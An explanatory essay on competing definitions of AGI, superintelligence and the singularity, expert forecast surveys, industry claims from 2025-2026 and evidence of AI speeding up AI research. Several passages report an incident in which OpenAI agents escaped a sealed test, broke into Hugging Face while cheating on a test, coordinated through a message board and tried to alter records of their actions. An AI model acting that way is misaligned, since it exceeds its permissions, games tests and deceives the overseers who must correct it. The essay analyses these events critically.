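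Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. With seven co-authors, Morris (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, separated performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The lowest level of general system is "Emerging". According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the levels above it are as follows:

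| Level | Performance required across most tasks |
|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

The scheme's labels also apply to narrow systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of around 2024 had only reached "Emerging AGI". Physical skills make a system more general, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the scheme does not require them. The scheme rates autonomy on a separate scale, whereas OpenAI's charter includes it in the definition of AGI.

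Under this scheme, a speaker who says "we have AGI" also has to say which level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, criticise the scheme for treating generality as binary, either narrow or general, and propose five degrees instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that the scheme has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. The laboratory that wrote the scheme still makes those decisions, and it also builds systems that it might want to place on the grid.

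*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. The group included prominent sceptics of current AI, such as Gary Marcus, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Google's former head Eric Schmidt. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test adapts the ones psychologists use on people and is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

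| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
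| Total | 27% | 57% |

The separate rows are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none in storing new long-term memories, so it could not stably learn from recent experience. The missing points may also be much harder to earn than the first ones, so a score of 57% does not mean a system is 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. As a result, a system that could not store any new long-term memories could still score 90%, although many employers would find it useless for a permanent job.

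Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude physical abilities and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so a score of 100% would not predict that AI was about to automate the economy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's 2026 follow-up to its levels, cites their work among existing measures and finds that these fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Eight years after OpenAI's charter, researchers were still proposing new tests for AGI and were not satisfied with each other's.

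### Superintelligence and "powerful AI"

Karnofsky quotes the definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in almost every field that matters. The definition concerns only ability, so a system that met it would count as a superintelligence even if it were locked in a laboratory.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to exceed humans across many domains and by a wide margin, and speakers tend to forget both requirements. A system that beats every mathematician is not superintelligent on that basis, because mathematics is one domain. A system slightly better than the best human at everything would reach DeepMind's Superhuman level but might not "greatly" exceed the best humans. Chalmers made the same distinction with the terms AI+ and AI++. Bostrom gives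 no measure for "greatly", so a company that claims to be close to superintelligence has wide latitude to decide when it has reached it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on a task, and running as millions of copies. Ord quotes two later versions, AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" from January 2025 and a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from a month later. The word "country" implies many systems, whereas one is enough to meet the usual definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, require only a single system as good as a well-educated adult.

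### One system under every term

Imagine a system that proves theorems beyond the reach of any human mathematician but does most other work worse than a typical skilled adult. It cannot run a household, because by Monday it has forgotten what the family told it on Friday. Hardly anyone outside a few mathematics departments uses it.

| Term | Does the system qualify? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
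| Superhuman narrow AI (Morris) | Yes | It beats every human in one field |
| Competent AGI (Morris) | No | It falls below the median skilled adult on most tasks |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | No | Mathematics is a small part of paid work |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, at most 90% | It earns nothing for storing memories |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | It excels in one domain |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | No | It is not smarter than people at almost all things |
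| Narrowly transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Perhaps | It could change one field irreversibly |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky's rough definition) | Not so far | No transition has followed from it |
| Recursive self-improvement | Unknown | It depends on whether its mathematics helps to build its successor |

A press officer could truthfully call this system "superhuman", and many readers would take that to mean superintelligent. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, its theorems would not raise its mathematics score above GPT-5's, because the scale stops at the mathematics of a well-educated adult.

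Whether the system counts as transformative AI could also change even if the system itself didn't. If one of its theorems led to a new source of energy twenty years later, historians might decide that the system had been transformative all along. Testers can check an ability before a launch, but they can only confirm in retrospect that a system meets Karnofsky's rough definition.

AI could also be transformative without the breadth that AGI requires. Karnofsky's example is AI that sharply reduces the labour needed to interpret large amounts of information. This would make mass surveillance far more effective and could reshape politics. Generality also does not guarantee a large effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a technology also has to keep improving, spread throughout the economy and give rise to complementary inventions before it changes society as a whole.

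Claims about how AI progress happens are independent of claims about what systems can do or what effects they have. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that "AI doing AI research" will determine the pace of progress within a few years. This doesn't require systems to reach any particular level of ability, and it would be true of mediocre systems if they were cheap and numerous enough.

### Why speakers prefer one term to another

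Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" partly because his organisation compared causes by how many people they affect and how deeply. It wanted a term about impact that avoided debates over whether machines could have consciousness or emotions. He also wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities, because their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. The term's breadth also supported his forecast of a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within twenty years, since a broader term is easier to satisfy. He wrote that it mattered to this view that there were many paths to transformative AI, not all of which required copying most functions of the human brain.

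Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that "AGI" and "human-level AI" draw attention to how closely a machine resembles a person, which may have little to do with its consequences. They also wanted a milder grade of "transformative" that the many researchers who thought radical change from AI was centuries away or impossible could discuss with colleagues who disagreed.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he avoids "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. He prefers "powerful AI", which he defines more specifically, but his summary of it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is still a dramatic description.

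Others have changed their wording without giving a reason. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses "AGI" twelve times. In testimony submitted to Congress that year, Jack Clark, then the company's communications director, described its goal as ensuring that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity" (Clark, 2018). This is the charter's mission with the contested term removed. He may have thought that members of Congress would not know what AGI was, or that they would find it far-fetched.

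Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated OpenAI's aims eight years later and mentioned AGI only twice. He wrote of "truly general AI" and of a future in which a handful of companies might control superintelligence, but defined neither term. Heise online interpreted this as a shift from the distant future to present questions of power. That reading is plausible, but the small number of mentions doesn't establish a motive, and OpenAI's mission sentence still includes a promise that AGI will benefit everyone.

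### The case against "AGI", and the reply

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a research goal under any definition. Their first complaint is that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use the same word seem to share an aim. The definitions they collected support this complaint. Marcus uses "AGI" for any flexible and general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are comparable to a human's or better. Another definition reserves it for AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which comes close to Bostrom's superintelligence. Two people using these definitions could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

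They also argue that a vague goal makes for bad science, because it is hard to say what result would count as failure. They say such a goal makes a choice about values, such as whose problems AI should solve first, look like a technical matter. They use the term "generality debt" for another problem, which is that a vague goal lets researchers put off deciding what a system should be general for. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals in parallel and choose them with help from more disciplines and from the communities that AI affects.

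Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the term AGI is vague, but they propose a fixed definition. They call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" and blame the vagueness for unproductive debates. Clark had hoped DeepMind's levels would settle the definition. In his newsletter, Import AI (2023), he wrote that people who had to define AGI in policy could perhaps just point to the levels and move on to larger questions, because the levels are based on human performance, which can be measured.

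Ord defends the term "AGI" without asking for it to be precise. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds, with AGI as the cloud and superintelligence as the clear air above it. From below, "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" are useful ideas, and they lead the hikers to bring ropes and cameras. Once the mist thickens around them, the hikers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but that does not mean there was no cloud.

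The analogy works well for planning. A government preparing for machines that can do most office work does not need to know exactly when they qualify. The analogy works less well for someone choosing next year's experiments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are most concerned with that case, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. Ord concedes that such terms become "markedly less useful" close to the threshold, and he thinks it is already debatable whether today's systems have crossed it. This is a serious problem for milestone announcements. "AGI" was a serviceable word in 2018, when nobody could claim to have built it, but when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in 2026, listeners needed to know which definition he meant.

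### How wording moves the forecasts of experts

Forecasts of advanced AI often refer to different milestones. Among those Ord collects, Daniel Kokotajlo's median year is 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's is 2032 for AI that learns white-collar jobs as easily as a person. Ord gives 2038 for transformative AI, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A headline that compared only the four dates would exaggerate the disagreement in some places and hide it in others.

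A small change in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* called the sample the largest of its kind at the time. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. On a separate question, it gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116.

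These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later than the first. In the comments on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard reports that the gap surprised the researchers who ran the survey. Perhaps "task" brings to mind something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility and dealing with other people. If so, AGI defined in terms of tasks will seem decades closer than AGI defined in terms of jobs, even to specialists.

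The headline date therefore depends on which question is used. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* observes that earlier summaries showed only the answers about tasks, which gave the much earlier date. It recommends combining the two questions. A combined date reflects both sets of answers, but it averages answers that contradict each other.

Bouchard's main target was a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, and in 2025 it gave the panellists three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could make a song that listeners judged equal to a major label's release. Household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. FRI asked what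 percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. FRI's announcement reported this as a "23% chance" of rapid progress, with AI writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and developing new cures for cancer. But the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

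The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much the possible readings differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it does not. The chance that the panel will declare progress rapid is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she correctly answered a question about the panel's verdict, she would seem much more confident of rapid progress than she is. FRI's actual question, about the share of panellists, requires yet another calculation. One respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted that he had misread the question.

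The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the report and the announcement within weeks. *Introducing LEAP* now carries a comment with the new wording, which says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. The correction accurately describes what FRI asked, but readers still can't tell from it which question each panellist thought they were answering.

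FRI chose the unusual format partly so that in 2030 it can count the votes and score the forecasters, which it could not do if it had asked only for opinions about progress. Ezra Karger of FRI added that the format separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what that person expects other experts to conclude. He also objected that critics were focusing on one question when several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. Titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the survey, but recommended also asking directly for the probability of each scenario.

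Bouchard's other objection, still unresolved, was that the list had no option below "slow" and so may have nudged panellists towards expecting fast progress. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best match" covers slower futures too. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, pointed out that panellists gave the slow scenario only 28%, so they can hardly have found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered, correctly, that the results of a single wording cannot show whether that wording biased them. Only a second version of the question could show that. Bouchard put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, while Murphy reported that other people had told FRI it had already happened.

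## Has the singularity begun? The claims of 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, Elon Musk and leading figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have said that the singularity or superintelligence has arrived, or is just arriving. Hardly any defined the word they used, so the best guide to what each meant is what they still expected to happen later.

### What the leaders said

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, opens with the claim that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". Altman then acknowledged that people still died of disease and that no robots walked the streets. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit" along a smooth exponential curve, with each new wonder soon becoming routine, but he did not explain what threshold on that curve humanity had crossed. His use of "singularity" follows the accelerating-change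 sense of the word, with a little of Good's mechanism added. People were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code unaided.

Altman went further in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes do not mention self-improvement. Altman spoke of a moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch without taking it seriously. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) reports that they were discussing superintelligent AI. By 2026, he may therefore have meant something closer to superintelligence than to the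 smooth curve in his blog post.

The remark had extra force because, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test.

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has made such announcements repeatedly. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"* reported that he spoke of an "intelligence Big Bang" at the presentation of his company's model Grok 4 in July 2025. Axios dates his argument that the singularity has arrived to January 2026, and quotes a post from summer 2026 in which he gave as a reason that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for about eighty years and at chess since the 1990s, so this reason does little to support his claim unless he specifies which things he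 means.

Musk also predicted that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all people in about five years, and that people might lose control of it completely within ten, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*. On his timeline, both events were still in the future on 22 November 2026, when he announced that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. He was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk named no model and gave no evidence.

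Others chose weaker words. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, has said we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies most of the climb is still to come. According to Axios, Amodei prefers "the AI exponential". An exponential has no turning point, so his phrase describes a trend rather than the start of a new age. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late November that "superintelligence is arriving", but Common Dreams reports that his warning about machines automating AI research concerned forthcoming models.

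### Jack Clark's argument

Marcus replied to the July announcements in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complaining that none of the executives had defined the term. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defined it three months later. On 17 October 2026 he lectured to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up overall scientific and technical progress, until people find it hard to keep up. He told the audience that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

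His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems now contribute at the frontier of science.
2. They also contribute to their own development.
3. Such contributions compound, because better AI helps to produce discoveries and infrastructure that make still better AI possible.
4. The pace of science as a whole will therefore rise.

The conclusion is a forecast. Clark expects the speed-up "in the coming years", but his definition describes a world in which it has already happened. By "begun" he must mean that the causes are at work, not that AI already designs its own successors. His introduction to the published text uses the milder phrase "early stages of the singularity". In a conversation with Wisdom of Crowds earlier in the year, he still placed recursive self-improvement in the future and named 2028 when pressed for a date.

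For the first premise, Clark cites AI systems that have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely. He is most impressed that a single frontier model is behind most of these uses. He is fairly cautious here, speaking of the "first signs" that AI "may be capable" of science at the frontier.

Critics have mostly attacked a stronger claim. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk in November that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Marcus lists ten tasks that Good's ultraintelligent machine should be able to do, taken from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and judges that current AI can do at most two. He has a stake in the bet and did this scoring himself.

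These are good answers to Musk, since superintelligence has to exceed people in nearly every field. They don't refute Clark's first premise, because a system can help to prove a theorem without being able to drive. But they do show a weakness in his case for using the word "singularity". He quotes Vinge on what happens when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and Vinge considered a superhuman mind essential. Clark's examples are of systems that contribute to research, often alongside people, which is an earlier stage than the one Vinge described.

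In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter challenge the second premise more directly, arguing that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To get a better model, a company has to start another training run, with new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of specialised chips.

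All of this may be true of a single model, but Good's mechanism does not require a machine to alter itself while running. It requires machines to help build better machines, which they can do through new training runs. The point about data is also weaker than it looks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. More than twenty people signed the paper, including Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

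Riemer and Peter are more convincing when they say that people still start every one of these improvements. They add that the systems pursue only goals that people give them. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group objected to Altman's claim on similar grounds, saying that in a singularity, AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. Who sets the goals matters a great deal for whether people stay in control, but it matters less for the pace of research, because a company that tells its models to make training more efficient has supplied the goal, and the loop can run with that goal.

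### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Most of the data on whether the contributions compound come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues cite two of its figures. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that Claude "leads", Anthropic's term for work AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

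The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the whole job. If AI did its 26% instantly while people did everything else at their old pace, the job would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or lower, because AI may have taken over the tasks that mattered least.

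Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. A common textbook formula shows how eight times as much code might only double output. If code has a weight of one third in research and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of the cube root of 8, which is 2. The result depends heavily on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were padding, the same formula would give a gain of about 1.6. Kwa assumed equal quality, and he disclosed that others at METR disagreed with him and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

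The estimates for Anthropic therefore vary enormously, depending on what they measure:

| What someone measured | Increase | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | Informal polls and interviews |
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic's count |
| A researcher's output, from coding agents alone | over 2 times | Kwa's inference from the code |
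| Growth rate of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of company data |

The largest figure has the weakest support. Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized the size and framing of a staff survey when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an earlier fourfold estimate and proposes a stricter test for such claims. Under this test, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

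The bottom row of the table is the basis for METR's November finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR roughly estimates, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

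The estimates have risen quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, so the rise in estimates does not show progress getting faster by the week. METR also warned that the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

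Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted the main finding that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. Some informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

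Measurements of publicly released models look different. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Human researchers invented these models, and the invention could have raised the rate of progress once without starting a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Since late 2024 the best score on Epoch's index has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. If such a loop were gaining strength across the industry, the yearly gain should be growing.

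Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress has not sped up, apart from a jump with Anthropic's model Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule that argument out. They do rule it out for Anthropic, but one company can speed up while the frontier doesn't, especially if it started from behind. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four possible explanations of the jump: catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills in carrying out long tasks, and a feedback loop, which Todd doubted at the time. METR's findings count against the training run as a cause of the longer trend and make AI assistance much more plausible than it was when Todd wrote, but they don't fully exclude catching up.

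Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, that speed-up alone doesn't amount to a self-sustaining loop. Better microscopes also speed up research without creating one. To sustain the loop, each improvement in AI has to bring enough additional research to overcome the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham took up this question for METR in July, and Chan and colleagues discuss it at length.

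The central quantity in their analysis is the return to research effort, r. It compares how fast the AI research workforce grows with how fast new ideas become harder to find, assuming that AI already does all the research. If r is below 1, progress slows; if it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate; and if it is above 1, progress accelerates while r stays there. An r above 1 corresponds to a positive exponent e in the equation for growth that feeds on itself.

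Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Several constraints could hinder this. A large training run can take three months or more, which is too long to fit into five weeks. Laboratories would have to improve the same model repeatedly after training, or make training far more efficient, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Computing power for experiments is another possible limit. The few available data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. The supply of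 internet text is also on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. Progress would then depend on models learning from data they generate, which works best where a computer can check the answer.

Chan and colleagues concluded that the productivity gains had "not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", although newer systems were probably getting close. Clark signed that statement about a month before he said in Bangkok that the singularity was here. These views are consistent because he uses "singularity" to mean a faster pace of science, not an intelligence explosion, but many in his audience would not have known the difference.

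METR's report came out two months after the paper and changed opinions. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against that policy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timeline forward by five months and now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). But the group still puts the intelligence explosion in the future. Its November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

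### From AI research to science as a whole

The step from faster AI research to faster science is the weakest part of Clark's argument. He starts by noting that for half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while the productivity of research has fallen. As a remedy, he imagined every scientist supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts on any problem, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). But so far, adding researchers has coincided with falling productivity. Extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and some important problems are hard to divide among many people.

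Clark could reply that expert AI systems cost far less than people and think faster, so using many of them makes up for falling returns. This may be right for mathematics, but it is much less convincing where researchers have to wait for cells to grow or a clinical trial to finish. The paper he signed in September acknowledges that even AI superior to people in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. It gives the example of a vaccine, which AI could help design quickly but which people must still make, distribute and give to each recipient.

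If machines cannot yet do physical work that children manage without training, as LeCun's remarks about driving and robots suggest, people will have to do much of the laboratory work. Clark points to systems that already operate laboratory equipment remotely. People installed and prepared that equipment, so these systems show that AI can automate parts of an experiment, but it is not yet clear how much of the rest it will automate.

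The lecture also cited a scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, that statisticians could check against actual output. In it, the annual output of the United States reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, up from $30.77 trillion, which would require growth of roughly 9% a year. Asianet's headline presents this as something Clark "sees" happening, although the scenario is the most extreme one the economists considered. If American output grew at that rate for several years, few people would still dispute that something extraordinary had begun. Marcus cites reports that large employers are hiring again after finding AI more expensive and more limited than they had hoped. These reports are reasonable evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but we can learn little from them about what happens inside an AI laboratory.

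### Which meanings of "begun" hold up

If "singularity" means accelerating change, the evidence supports the claim that it has begun only for AI itself, which has been improving faster since about 2024. Epoch's comparison of curves supports this for released models, and METR's report does so for Anthropic from late 2025 on. No comparable measurement shows that science as a whole has sped up, so by Clark's own definition the singularity has not yet arrived.

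Superintelligence does not yet exist by the ordinary definition. The best systems may outperform any mathematician on some problems, but they still have gaps that no superintelligent system would have. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it takes them hours or days. Kurzweil's merger of people with machines through brain implants has not happened either.

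A singularity could also begin with humans losing control of AI, and the main evidence for this is the Hugging Face incident. Marcus dismisses it as a drill because a person at OpenAI launched the test, the usual safeguards were off, and a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. He is right that people could have stopped it, and OpenAI did shut the models down, but the episode was still serious. OpenAI had told about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, and according to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a message board, coordinated the attack and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The people who launched the test did not choose any of that. The incident supports the claim that a company lost control of its agents for a while, but not that humanity has lost control of AI.

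The horizon meaning, that nobody can see ahead any more, fits the evidence poorly. In his 2025 post, Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and Clark's examples suggest that he was about right. A forecast that comes true a year after someone declares the event horizon crossed is a small piece of evidence against the declaration. Forecasters do make large errors, as Greenblatt's estimate shows. The AI Futures Project still offers a forecast of whether AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, though its probability range of 35% to 65% is not much help to anyone making plans.

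The intelligence explosion is the only meaning of "singularity" that the evidence cannot yet settle. AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and METR found its contribution growing over time, but a one-off gain from a powerful new tool would look much the same at this stage. If another review in late 2027 again found progress at about twice the old rate, a one-off gain would be the better explanation. Progress at four or five times the old rate, after allowing for computing power and staff, would be very hard to explain without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

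## Overstatement: what makes a claim hype

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any performance claim, story about capabilities or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Tone is a poor guide to whether a claim fits this definition, although people tend to call a claim hype when it sounds excited. ARC Prize celebrated GPT-6 Astra's results, but it also published the scores behind its enthusiasm. A dry sentence in a technical paper can claim far more than its authors tested.

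For Thais, a claim about an ability has empirical support only if properly designed, reproducible research demonstrates the ability, it carries over to settings outside the original experiment, and the speaker describes it precisely. Saying that a model understands language because it scored well on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, is imprecise even if the score is correct. She considers a claim theoretically supported if it can be proved from statistics or mathematics.

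### Testing the definition

Taken literally, this definition also covers unsupported claims that AI is weak, such as a critic's untested claim that no language model can plan a holiday. It would be strange to call that hype, so the definition should add that a claim is hype only if it attributes more capability to AI than the evidence supports.

Forecasts are harder to judge because no experiment can demonstrate what AI will do in 2035. Applied strictly, Thais's standard would rule out every forecast, however cautious. She comes close to this when she calls the expectation of near-term AGI perhaps the most widespread belief about AI without a scientific basis. It seems fairer to ask whether a forecaster's confidence matches the evidence. "AGI might arrive within ten years" needs much less support than "AGI will arrive in 2027".

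Thais also doesn't specify when the support has to exist, and a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true. On 1 September 2026, people at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company later realised that the rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved a related problem that is not on the list. Less than twelve weeks later, machine-checked proofs existed for two Millennium problems, so the rumour had more or less come true. It was still hype on 1 September, because the work behind it did not support it. The rumour also helped bring about the later proofs, since OpenAI names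 it as one reason it set its agents to work on the problems.

Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence for it when it was made, because judging it by how it turns out would reward lucky guesses. Thais cites Elon Musk's 2015 statement that self-driving was almost a solved problem. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but his statement was still hype because the cars of 2015 gave him no grounds for saying "almost". By the same reasoning, a well-supported claim that turns out to be wrong is a mistake rather than hype.

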